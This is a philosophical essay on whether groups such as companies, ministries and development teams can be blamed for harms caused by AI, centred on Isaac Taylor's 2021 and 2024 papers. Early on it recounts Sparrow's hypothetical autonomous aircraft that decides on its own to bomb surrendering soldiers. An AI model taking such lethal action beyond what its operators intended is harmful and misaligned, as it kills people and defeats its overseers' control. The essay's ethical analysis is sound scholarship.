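# Isaac Taylor on collective responsibility for harms caused by artificial intelligence

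## The responsibility gap and the idea of blaming a group

Isaac Taylor is a Reader in practical philosophy at Stockholm University who writes on artificial intelligence, war and counterterrorism. Before moving to Stockholm in 2020, he was a research fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, where, according to Stockholm University's page *Isaac Taylor*, he worked with public bodies on the ethics of new military technology. He asks who, if anyone, deserves the blame when an AI system causes a harm that no individual controlled or foresaw. One possible answer is that a group does. Taylor defended a version of this answer for autonomous weapons in 2021. In 2024 he applied it to AI systems generally and concluded that it closes little of the responsibility gap.

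The responsibility at issue is moral responsibility, which means being open to justified blame or praise for an outcome. Someone can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. For example, a driver who has an unexpected heart attack at the wheel may cause a crash and deserve no blame. Moral responsibility also differs from legal liability, since a court can make a firm pay damages for something that was nobody's fault.

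### How a machine that learns opens a gap

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an outcome only if they had enough control over it (the control condition) and either foresaw it or should have foreseen it (the knowledge condition). A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to warrant blame but nobody can properly be blamed. The name goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

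Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what the device will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. We blame whoever lit a candle if it burns normally and the house catches fire, but we blame the maker if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is at fault. A NASA technician who steers a Mars rover by radio, through a sandstorm and with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, may lose it in a hole, and society absorbs the loss.

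Now suppose the rover learns. It stores video images of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each stretch was, and uses that record to steer. It then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover's decision rested on data it collected after landing. Matthias thinks this will happen more often as programming changes. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and fix any error. In a neural network, what the system has learned is stored in a large table of numerical weights, and nobody can read it off directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes in order to improve, so its designer cannot aim to remove them all. Matthias considers this a social problem rather than just bad luck because we depend on such machines and are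 not going to give them up.

Matthias's medical example is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, meant for rural places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made sure it would rarely miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in exchange. A false alarm can cause a patient considerable expense and distress, yet Matthias holds that the programmer is not to blame for it. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the purpose of a system built for places without one.

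This is a weaker case than the rover. The programmer foresaw that there would be false alarms, though not each particular one, and is excused because the trade-off was reasonable. Matthias also sets statistical knowledge aside rather quickly. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't usefully answer who is responsible when one fails. But people who knowingly risk other people's lives are often held responsible for the result, and this objection is more serious when the machine is a weapon.

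### Sparrow's three candidates

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, raises the question of responsibility in war. He imagines that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that neither a targeting error nor confused orders caused the attack. The weapon had full information and reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the killing would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try in this case.

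The programmers are an obvious candidate for blame, since the weapon is presumably not supposed to behave like this, and Sparrow agrees that they are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned their customer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the risk. Sparrow's more important reason for not blaming the programmers is that a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

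That leaves the commanding officer, whom armed forces prefer to hold responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may miss, and is responsible for the resulting deaths even though nobody intended them. If an autonomous weapon were merely erratic, the officer who launched it would be responsible in the same way. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does, so convicting the officer would mean punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

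This step in the argument is the easiest to resist. Sparrow concedes that it remains "somewhat mysterious" in what sense such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target, and that smart weapons are supposed to be more reliable. An officer who launches one knowing that it may, rarely, commit an atrocity has still chosen to run that risk. The best reply on Sparrow's behalf is probably that running a risk is a lesser wrong than ordering a massacre, so the officer deserves some blame, but much less than the crime warrants.

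Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be morally responsible for what they do. For Sparrow, holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a fit target of blame and therefore of punishment, and punishment has to make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and only if we would owe it something on finding out that it was innocent. A machine that met these conditions would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk.

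Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He expects the weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. Because he thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. Having a human approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the pace of combat and weak communication links to force that human out of the decision.

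### What a gap costs

Sparrow gives several reasons why it matters if nobody is to blame. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) adds some that apply outside war.

- Relatives of the dead get no answer. Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.
- The dead do not get the respect due to them. If nobody has to own the decision to kill, Sparrow writes, we treat our enemies like vermin.
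- Courts have nobody they can justly punish, and the threat of prosecution no longer restrains anyone. Sparrow expects disastrous effects on how armies fight.
- Victims have no one who can aptly apologise to them, and may find it hard to get compensation.
- The wish to blame someone may land on a person who does not deserve it, such as Sparrow's officer.

Strictly, the last of these problems comes from pretending that there is no gap. The others are also separate from one another. Victims can be compensated without a culprit, since, as Matthias points out, taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. But an apology means little from someone who did nothing wrong. And Da Silva observes that explaining how a harm came about may do nothing for a victim who wants redress. So a proposal can name somebody to blame and still leave most of the problems unsolved,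 or reduce some of them without finding anybody to blame.

Da Silva also describes gaps more broadly than Matthias does. There can be a gap even when some individuals deserve some blame, if their shares add up to less than the harm seems to call for. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, because on reflection nobody thinks that blame is due.

### When the organisation is the suspect

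Sparrow does not include the army or the arms company, as organisations, in his list of candidates. Individualism, the view that only individual people can be morally responsible, alone or together, would exclude them.

Because of the words "or together", an individualist can accept joint responsibility. If two people carrying a wardrobe downstairs drop it on a neighbour, they are responsible together for something they did together, and the pair is not a third party that also bears responsibility. But an individualist has to reject corporate responsibility, which belongs to an organisation itself, whether or not its members share it.

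Defenders of corporate responsibility often cite the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, takes the example from his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but the courts found no individual whose fault matched the scale of the disaster. List warns against concluding from this that the company must have been to blame. Blaming only individuals may leave gaps, and gaps may be bad, but it does not follow that some group is responsible. People can die in a freak stampede in a town centre without any pedestrian, police officer or local authority having done wrong, and in that case nobody is to blame. Anyone who wants to blame the ferry company first has to show that it is the kind of thing that can deserve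 blame.

List and Pettit tried to show this in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and they did it in two stages. The first is to establish that some groups are agents at all. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the conditions, which apply to agents of every kind:

- it has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs;
- it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals;
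- it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A group agent is an organised group that meets all three conditions as a group. The conditions are easy to meet, and List allows that a thermostat meets them. A crowd of pedestrians does not, and neither does a set of villagers who merely cooperate on some project. The argument that firms and states are literally agents is that economists and political scientists cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. List takes this only as good provisional evidence.

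The second stage concerns blame, where a thermostat obviously fails. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, sets out List and Pettit's three conditions for a group agent to be morally responsible:

- it faces a choice that matters morally, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong;
- it has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge its options morally;
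- it has the control it needs to choose between them.

Volkswagen's breach of emissions law meets all these requirements. The extra pollution harmed other people, the company understood this, and nobody forced it to break the law. The requirements about evidence and control are the knowledge and control conditions applied to an organisation. To be responsible, a company must therefore pass the same tests that Matthias's programmer and Sparrow's officer fail, and it must do so through its own procedures, records and committees.

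Piovarchy does not accept these conditions. He imagines a company whose constitution forbids it to count environmental damage as a reason against anything. List and Pettit's conditions excuse the company because it cannot choose otherwise, but the villagers whose water it poisons would be baffled to hear that. Piovarchy would blame a group for the objectionable judgements its actions express, even if it could not have made better ones. He also discusses an objection from the philosopher Thompson, who argues that a group can act as if it feels guilty but cannot care about the people it has wronged. Sparrow's argument about machines raises a similar difficulty. If punishment requires suffering, a company can no more be punished than a robot can, since List himself holds that group agents have no conscious experience. The corporate punishments List has in mind, such as fines and operating bans,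 may deter, but by Sparrow's standard they would not count as punishing the company.

### A decision that most of the board rejects

A company's view can differ from the view of most of the people in charge, so talk of the company's own judgement is not always shorthand for theirs. The following case, about an invented company, illustrates this.

Three directors have to decide whether to release a diagnostic AI. The company's rule is to release a product if and only if it is well tested and its use is lawful. The board votes on those two questions and applies the rule to the results.

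| | Well tested? | Lawful to use? | So release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each premise passes by 2 votes to 1, so the company releases the product, yet only Director A favours release. If the board had voted directly on release, it would have kept the product in the laboratory. List gives a more extreme version with three judges and three questions, in which the court finds a defendant liable although every judge thinks the defendant is not. Well-run groups face the same problem, because a democratic group that wants consistent judgements on connected questions cannot, in general, follow its majority on every one of them.

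Some time after the release, the product harms patients in a way that nobody predicted.

Directors B and C can each say that they thought the release was wrong. An individualist might answer that all three directors made a difference, because each premise would have failed with one fewer "yes". That is true, but Director B would have held the product back on other grounds, and is hardly at fault for an honest and careful "yes" to the question about testing. People can also be responsible for their roles in an organisation, such as designing a bad decision procedure. List accepts this, and denies only that these individual shares must add up to the group's responsibility.

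So the decision to release can be the company's own. But the knowledge condition applies to the company as well, so it is to blame for what happened to the patients only if it should have foreseen the harm, given its test records, staff and reporting lines.

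## Taylor's 2021 case for blaming groups over autonomous weapons

If a company can deserve blame for releasing a diagnostic system, an arms company or a defence ministry might deserve it for the people its weapons kill. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, argues along these lines about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Such weapons may already have been used in combat. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, cites a United Nations report that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 circles over an area and uses machine learning to classify what it detects.

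Reconstructed from the paper's abstract, Taylor's argument runs as follows:

1. If no human can properly answer for what these weapons do, that counts against using them.
2. Individuals can be responsible for some of what the weapons do, but not for all of it.
3. Group agents within the military-industrial complex can bear responsibility where individuals cannot. (The complex is the network of armed forces, government bodies and arms companies that develops and uses weapons.)
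4. The complex as a whole can bear responsibility too.
5. Assigning responsibility to these groups may therefore close the gap, or at least reduce its costs.
6. So using autonomous weapons may be morally permissible in more cases than the gap seemed to allow.

Steps 3 and 4 need separate defences, because a ministry and a network of ministries, armies and companies are very different things.

### Where individual blame runs out

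Oimann distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack. Both use the weapon to commit a crime, and both are to blame. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human intended the harm or acted carelessly.

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can deal with the problem. The chain of command already divides responsibility between decision makers at different levels and limits what each may do, so he would hold a weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors responsible for its actions. Taylor's second step implies that this approach will sometimes fail, as an invented case can show.

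Suppose a defence ministry buys an attack drone to guard a desert border. The contract asks for tests in the desert, and the manufacturer carries them out properly. Two years later, a different office in the ministry clears the drone for use in a farming valley. That office knows the drone passed its tests but not where they took place, because the ministry's certificates have no space for the location. The certificate form dates from a time when the ministry mostly bought artillery shells, which work much the same in a valley as in a desert. A commander relies on the clearance. The drone misidentifies farm workers carrying irrigation pipes as fighters with rocket launchers, and kills six of the workers.

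Schulzke could trace blame up the chain to the officials who gave the clearance. If they had reason to doubt the certificate, they are to blame. But if the certificates had always been reliable, they acted reasonably on the information they had, and so did everyone else.

Oimann objects that Taylor, like some other writers, attributes responsibility gaps partly to the number of people involved. Oimann argues that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so one person's share does not shrink when others join in. Oimann also thinks these writers confuse true responsibility gaps, in which there is not even a group to blame, with "the problem of many hands", in which a group is responsible but it seems unfair to hold its members responsible.

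The point about numbers is correct, but the drone case doesn't depend on many people being involved. Two officials would be enough if each knew only half of what mattered. The distinction also does little to weaken Taylor's argument. If the ministry turns out to be to blame for the six deaths, then on Oimann's definitions this was a problem of many hands that looked like a responsibility gap, and Taylor can accept that description.

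### The ministry and the manufacturer

To count as a group agent, an organisation needs a way of making decisions that are its own, like the three directors' votes on the diagnostic AI. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins (2018) allows that one person may dictate the group's decisions, so a ministry that answers to a single minister can qualify. The members also don't need a common goal. A criminal organisation can be an agent even if it keeps its members in separate cells, and presumably so can a secret weapons programme whose staff know only their own part.

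An arms company passes this test easily. A defence ministry is a little less clear, since it is part of the state and the government can overrule it. But List counts whole states as group agents, so if the ministry is only part of one, the blame can go to the state.

Blame requires moral understanding, knowledge and control as well as agency. List points out that many organisations have compliance departments and ethics committees, which let them judge what is permissible and act accordingly. Outsiders can challenge such an organisation with moral reasons and get reasons in reply, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable".

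The ministry differs most from its officials on the knowledge condition. List requires an agent to have the relevant information or reasonable access to it. One office knew about the desert tests and another knew about the valley, so a phone call between them would have revealed the danger, but neither had any reason to make it. The ministry could have designed its certificates to bring the two facts together, and it could have withheld the clearance. It therefore seems to be at fault even though none of its present officials is. An individualist will ask who designed the certificate, but that person may have designed it well for the weapons of the time.

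This defence of step 3 does not cover cases where a ministry, too, takes every reasonable precaution and its weapon still kills the wrong people. Oimann describes an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare such deaths to the collapse of a bridge. Engineers may reasonably decide not to build for a once-in-a-century storm, and if that storm destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame. Looking to organisations instead of individuals does not change this, because a careful organisation is no more at fault than a careful person. Anyone who thinks such deaths call for blame therefore still faces a responsibility gap.

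### Whether a company has a will of its own

Some philosophers would reject step 3 no matter how badly the ministry behaved. The individualist H. D. Lewis argued in *Collective Responsibility* (1948) that nobody can be responsible for what somebody else does, and he thought collective blame was barbarous.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued against holding companies morally responsible in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). In his view, people are morally responsible for an act when they intend it and carry it out through bodily movements that they directly control. A company has no body, and the employees who perform its acts control their own movements, so the company itself never both intends an act and carries it out. Velasquez also worried that blaming companies lets the guilty people inside them escape blame. That is a real danger with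 weapons, since a ministry may well prefer an inquiry that faults only its procedures.

List and Pettit reply that a group can control what happens through its members. In *Group Agency* they compare this to a closed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule breaks the glass, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. In the same way, one official signs the drone's clearance, but the ministry's rules made sure that some official would. The ministry and the official both have control, at different levels, so blaming the ministry doesn't excuse an official who knew better. List holds that members can be responsible for what their organisation does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. Merely taking part is not enough, because people can contribute without knowing it.

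This answers Velasquez's objection about bodies, since we hold generals responsible even though other people fire the guns. It does less to show that a company has a mind, because the temperature of water doesn't intend anything. To show that a company has a mind, List and Pettit rely on their argument from social science and on an organisation's ability to respond to moral reasons. A critic can say that an organisation responds only because the people in it do, but List thinks this would not matter as long as the organisation as a whole can respond.

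In the drone case, List seems to be right. If the families ask why the ministry cleared the drone, the answer is in its rules and files, and no single official could have given it from memory. The ministry can also recognise that its rules were bad and change them. Blaming the ministry is therefore more than a figure of speech, though this may not persuade someone who thinks only a being with feelings can deserve blame.

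### Blaming the whole complex

Suppose instead that the manufacturer's engineers had noticed that the drone confuses pipes with rocket launchers. They thought this harmless in an empty desert, and the contract did not require them to report it. Only the ministry knew that the drone was going to the valley. This time no single organisation had both facts, but the manufacturer and the ministry together did.

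Cases like this make step 4 appealing. Oimann notes that autonomous weapons blur the line between developers and users, because developers now make some of the targeting decisions that soldiers used to make. If the decision to kill is spread across a company and an army, it is natural to want to blame a group that includes both.

But the military-industrial complex does not look like a group agent. Collins describes collectives, such as the fossil fuel lobby, whose members work towards a common goal and adjust to one another but have no procedure for deciding anything as a group. The complex is at best such a collective. A contract binds the company and the ministry, but each signs it for itself, and the complex's "decision" is just the company's decision plus the ministry's.

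Such a collective can still cause harm. If this manufacturer had turned the contract down, another would probably have built a similar drone, so the complex may explain the deaths better than any one company does. Collins doubts that such a collective can deserve blame. We usually assume that anyone to blame for something had an obligation not to do it. To blame a collective that cannot deliberate, we would have to give up that assumption or attribute obligations to something that cannot reason about them. Collins suggests blaming each member for its own part. In the drone case, that would mean blaming the company for keeping quiet about a known fault and the ministry for not asking, which takes us back to step 3.

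Taylor may not need the complex to be an agent. Oimann lists him among philosophers who consider groups "nonagential". That description can hardly apply to the companies and ministries, which he calls group agents, but it would fit the complex as a whole. The complex might then be responsible in the way that two people who drop a wardrobe are, except that its members are organisations. (Seumas Miller would instead assign such joint responsibility to individuals.) Joint responsibility is plausible when a company and a ministry plan a weapon together and each knows what the other is doing. It is much less plausible for the whole complex, which includes organisations that had nothing to do with the drone.

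### Closing the gap or reducing its costs

The responsibility gap closes only if some group deserves the blame, but its bad effects are easier to reduce. The ministry can open its files to the families, apologise for its procedures and pay compensation, and the threat of losing contracts may make the manufacturer test more carefully. All of this is worthwhile even if the ministry deserves less blame than six deaths seem to call for. However, Taylor argued in 2024 that collective responsibility would not remove the gap's bad effects.

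The word "assigning" in step 5 could mean finding that a ministry was to blame, or giving the ministry the job of answering for the weapon. A government can give a ministry that job by decree, and victims might benefit, but the decree cannot make the ministry blameworthy.

Taylor says that if responsibility gaps are an ethical barrier to using autonomous weapons, and if his argument is sound, it may show that their use is permissible in more cases. Other objections remain, such as the doubt that a machine can tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. If the reconstruction above is right, the range of permissible cases also depends on who has the weapon, because a state that records its decisions and investigates its mistakes is better placed to answer for what a drone does than a militia that bought one on the black market.

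Step 1 is also open to dispute. Oimann reports an earlier argument by Patrick Taylor Smith that war already produces many deaths for which nobody is responsible, because human soldiers also act in ways that their commanders neither ordered nor could have foreseen. If so, it is unclear why a responsibility gap should rule out autonomous weapons in particular. This doesn't make the gap acceptable, and it may mean that armies should be held responsible for more of what their soldiers do.

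### Other ways to spread responsibility

List, Smith and Niël Conradie made related proposals between 2021 and 2023. List's is the most radical, because he thinks an AI system could itself be responsible in the way a company can. He regards companies as a sort of AI system that runs on people and rules instead of electronics. To be responsible, a machine would have to meet the same conditions as a company. List does not claim that any existing system does, but he sees no barrier in principle.

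He describes two ways to build such a machine. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but the rules are extremely hard to write down. Or they could train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. List thinks regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on that responsibility in full. He proposes a similar rule for powerful organisations, which supports Taylor's view. Under this rule, an arms company could operate only if it had procedures that made it fit to answer for its actions.

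The arrangement with legal representatives has the same weakness as assigning responsibility by decree, since a representative can take over the duty to pay but not the blame. List also admits that companies differ from machines, because people make up a company but only build and operate an AI system. This difference may matter to the families in the valley, since a ministry, unlike a drone, includes people who speak for it and can at least regret what it did.

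Conradie, in *Autonomous Military Systems* (2023), treats the machine as part of a collective that also includes people, without requiring the machine itself to be a moral agent. He blames the collective for what the system does and considers how to share the burdens that follow. This usefully separates deserving blame from having to put things right, since a taxpayer may have to help compensate the families without having done anything wrong. But the proposal depends on which collective we choose. A military unit with a clear command structure can make decisions of its own, but if the collective has to include the manufacturer, it may be no more of an agent than the military-industrial complex.

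Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, proposes that institutions distribute accountability according to what is fair and effective, instead of first working out who is morally responsible. His example is a drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and instantly classifies somebody inside as a combatant. It uses radar and other sensors that its commander cannot easily interpret, and it acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Smith thinks it would be unfair to hold the commander fully responsible.

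Smith would therefore split accountability into its different forms. The company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, the commander's career might suffer, and somebody else might be criminally liable. Smith borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to find a fair division. He asks us to imagine choosing the rules without knowing whether we will be a politician, an arms executive or a young lieutenant. Nobody who might turn out to be the lieutenant would agree to rules that protect executives. Smith expects rules chosen this way to hold civilian leaders, contractors and defence officials accountable, as well as soldiers.

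This works well for compensation and careers, which we often distribute without looking for someone to blame. It is harder to accept for prison sentences, because people behind the veil would presumably also refuse to risk punishment for something they could not have prevented. Smith asks who should bear which consequences instead of who deserves blame, so his proposal makes the gap less harmful but does not close it.

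Smith, who has taught military ethics to officers and naval cadets, gives a good example of what the usual approach misses. He has seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics, which indirectly influence what weapons the armed forces buy. The simulations contained no civilians. On the usual approach, the consultants' contribution to any later killing is too indirect for them to be blamed, while the lieutenant who goes into combat with the resulting weapons is held responsible for what those weapons do.

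## Taylor's 2024 argument that blaming groups closes little of the gap

Taylor soon became less hopeful about blaming groups. In October 2022 he presented a paper called *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* at a seminar in Stockholm, and *Philosophy & Technology* published it in 2024. It covers AI that makes high-stakes decisions in general, not only weapons.

Taylor examines the view, which he attributes to "philosophers and practitioners", that a group of individuals might be morally responsible for what an AI system brings about even when no individual is, and that we therefore have less to fear from using AI. He argued much the same about weapons in 2021, but in 2024 he concludes that collective responsibility is "of limited use in filling the responsibility gap".

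In the seminar abstract on Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022) page, Taylor already concludes that blaming groups closes little of the gap, but he gives his reasons only in the published abstract. He considers several existing models of when a group is collectively responsible for something and finds that some do not apply to AI. Others may apply, but the responsibility they establish would not solve the problems caused by a responsibility gap, such as the lack of justified punishment or a meaningful apology.

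Taylor does not name the models in the abstract, so any list of them is a reconstruction. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, notes that people use "collective responsibility" to mean either that many individuals each bear some responsibility or that a collective agent, such as an organisation, bears it. Corporate and joint responsibility are therefore obvious candidates. A third candidate is the idea that even a loose collection of people can be responsible.

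The diagnostic AI that the three directors released, which is not Taylor's example, shows how each account might fail. Suppose the product looks for cancer in tissue slides and keeps learning from the slides clinics send it. A year after the release, several clinics switch to a cheaper stain that leaves the tissue slightly paler. The system starts to miss cancers, and forty patients get their diagnosis too late.

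### The company

Corporate responsibility fits the company fairly well, since it makes its own decisions and could withdraw the product at any time. It is harder to determine whether the company should have known about the stain.

Suppose one clinic had phoned the helpdesk about odd results, and another had told a salesperson that it was changing its stain, but nobody at the company heard about both. The company would be at fault for having no way to connect the two reports, even if every employee did their job properly. The defence ministry with the badly designed certificates was at fault in the same way. In cases like these, blaming a group does add something.

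Now suppose that nobody phoned, that the company had tested the product thoroughly on every stain then in use, and that whatever the system later learned from the pale slides was hidden in its numerical weights. The company then knew no more than its staff did. Looking at the company instead of its staff helps when different people hold pieces of knowledge that nobody has combined, but not when nobody knows or has recorded the crucial piece, as with Matthias's learning rover. This is probably the best reason to agree with Taylor that blaming groups instead of individuals will help in few additional cases.

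The company may still be blameworthy for selling a learning system when it knew that such systems sometimes go wrong in unexpected ways. But the directors knew this too, so they would be to blame as individuals, and there would be no need to blame the company as well.

When the company is to blame, it can explain, apologise and pay, as the ministry could, but this may not satisfy the patients. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) doubt that people who work in a heavily automated organisation can respond properly to a patient's feelings about a harm, even if the organisation has good values. They compare these workers to a helpless airline agent.

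Punishing the company is harder still, because a large fine hurts shareholders and the employees who lose their jobs, some of whom may have argued against the release. If a small company goes bankrupt after the first few lawsuits, the patients will have nobody left to blame, though an insurer may pay them.

### The development team

Joint responsibility requires less organisation. On the usual view, a shared plan is enough, as long as each person knows that the others are doing their part. The engineers who built the diagnostic AI clearly met this condition in building it. If they built it carelessly, they are jointly to blame.

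Missing forty cancers was not part of their plan, though, so they are to blame for it only if they should have foreseen it. Suppose one engineer knew that the system was sensitive to colour, and another knew that clinics sometimes change their stains. They shared an office and had good reason to discuss possible faults, but never did. We can blame them together for that, but each also deserves some individual blame for not raising the subject, as an individualist would agree. If neither had any reason to raise it, working as a team does not give them one. Joint responsibility therefore tends to appear where individuals were already to blame, so it does little to fill the gap.

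A patient would still gain something from blaming the engineers, because engineers, unlike a company, can feel remorse, and a court can make them suffer. But failing to mention something to a colleague is a small fault compared with forty late diagnoses, and it would be unjust to punish the engineers as if they had caused all that harm deliberately. Da Silva mentions two real disasters that philosophers discuss as similar cases: the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez and a plane crash on Mount Erebus in Antarctica. People were responsible for both, but according to leading theories their joint responsibility does not cover all the harm.

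### The chain of suppliers, developers and users

Many people besides the engineers contributed to the missed cancers. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) lists engineers, data curators, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users among those who shape a modern AI system. In this case, the chain might begin with a hospital that sold its old slides to a data broker ten years ago and end with a nurse who ordered the new stain. These people never made a decision together and had no common plan, so neither corporate nor joint responsibility applies to them as a group.

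That may underestimate how closely some of them work together. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Custers, Lahmann and Scott describe the development, deployment and use of complex technologies as processes of cooperation and co-creation that don't divide clearly into stages. A clinic whose pathologists spent months adjusting the system with the company's engineers might well share responsibility with them, but the hospital that sold its slides still would not.

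Another possibility comes from the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act together, if any reasonable person would have seen what to do. Her best-known example is a group of train passengers who watch one man attack another and do nothing, although together they could easily have stopped him. In the diagnostic case, nobody in the chain could see that anything needed doing until the first missed cancers were discovered. After that, the clinics, the company and the regulator might be to blame for not pooling their reports. That blame would cover the harm to later patients but not to the earliest ones.

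Even then, nobody speaks for the chain, so nobody can apologise for it, and a court has nothing to punish. The problem gets worse as the group gets larger. Coeckelbergh suggests that if an AI system picks up a bias present in the English language, responsibility may lie with the whole community of English speakers, past and present. Even if it does, a victim can hardly demand an explanation from all of them.

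*Delegated agency* recommends governance structures that keep responsibility traceable across all these people. Good records would show which clinic changed its stain and when, but not that the clinic did anything wrong.

It would be more promising for the patients if people in the chain took on responsibility voluntarily. Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, call this "shared responsibilization". They borrow the term from the philosopher John Danaher, who uses it for one way of coping with tragic choices, which is to accept the decision as one's own instead of passing it to someone else. Lang and colleagues extend it to cases such as a radiologist deferring to an AI system without being able to know whether it is right. Before using the diagnostic AI, the company and the clinics could agree to answer for any missed cancers, whoever was at fault.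 The forty patients would then have someone to question and someone who had promised to make amends. But nobody could justly be sent to prison on that basis, because people can volunteer to answer for a mistake they didn't make.

### Whether Taylor took back his 2021 conclusion

Taylor's new conclusion presumably applies to weapons too, although in the 2024 abstract he does not mention weapons or the 2021 paper, or retract his earlier view. A decision to kill is a high-stakes decision, and Wood (2024), in a reply published that April, treated the paper as relevant to responsibility in war.

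In 2021 Taylor said that blaming groups might close the gap for autonomous weapons, or at least reduce its costs. In 2024 he says that collective responsibility, even where it exists, "will not be sufficient to remove the costs". The more modest of the two 2021 claims can still stand, because blaming groups could reduce the costs without removing them.

The hope of closing the gap is much harder to defend, because if blaming groups fills little of the gap for AI in general, weapons would have to be an exception. Some facts support this, since armies keep records and have clear chains of command, and a defence ministry is unlikely to go bankrupt. But a ministry is no better than a medical company at predicting what a learning system will do, and military secrecy may deny the families of the dead an explanation. Taylor does not claim in the paper's abstract that weapons are an exception.

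Taylor narrowed his view without withdrawing it. The narrower view gives weaker support to his suggestion that autonomous weapons may be permissible in more cases than the gap seemed to allow. That suggestion relied on the idea that blaming groups might close the gap, but doing so now seems only to make it somewhat smaller. Taylor still regards the loss of responsibility as a problem. According to Stockholm University, one of his two current projects is about how AI might undermine responsibility and democratic governance, and how to prevent this.

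### Storrs-Fox on groups that include machines

The groups discussed so far consist of people or organisations of people. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers organisations in which AI systems are members too. He also gave a talk in July 2025 on whether such a group can be blameworthy, according to the agenda for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

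He begins with an organisation of people, Britain's National Health Service, which gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk of infection. An official inquiry found that the state had covered this up. Many people contributed, but each may have been only slightly responsible. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state was fully to blame for the whole catastrophe.

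In his view, the state could be to blame because it could understand moral matters through its members. A dog that dirties a carpet has no such understanding, which is why we do not think it guilty, and many philosophers think the same of present AI systems. When an organisation replaces some of its staff with AI systems, the remaining people can still supply the moral understanding. But Storrs-Fox adds that a group is to blame for a particular action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires people to play the right role in bringing the action about.

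Suppose the diagnostic company lets one AI system read the complaints from clinics and another retrain the product every night. The directors meet four times a year. They understand that missing a cancer is terrible, but they have no opportunity to apply this to last night's update. Storrs-Fox's condition suggests that the company may not be to blame for the update, however bad it was. A company could escape blame by automating enough of its work, so he wants regulators to pay attention to which parts of a company's work people still do.

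We also cannot always blame the human members alone as a group. Storrs-Fox points out that a company's left-handed employees are not a group agent, because they have no goals or actions as a group. They still would not be a group agent if AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees and they were the only humans left.

If people hold the right positions, he thinks the whole group can be responsible for what an AI member does, because the AI's action is the group's action. He expects this to help with responsibility gaps, and would often require AI agents to act, as far as possible, only as members of such groups.

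Storrs-Fox does not mention Taylor, but the proposal bears directly on Taylor's argument. It makes the corporate account fit more cases, since a company could no longer treat its AI system's decision as external. It helps less with the question of what the company knows. A company may have the right people in the right roles, all of whom care about patients, and still have no way of knowing that a pale stain causes its product to make mistakes. One could argue that if the AI system is a member, the company knows whatever information the system has about the pale slides. That conclusion seems premature while nobody can extract that information from its weights.

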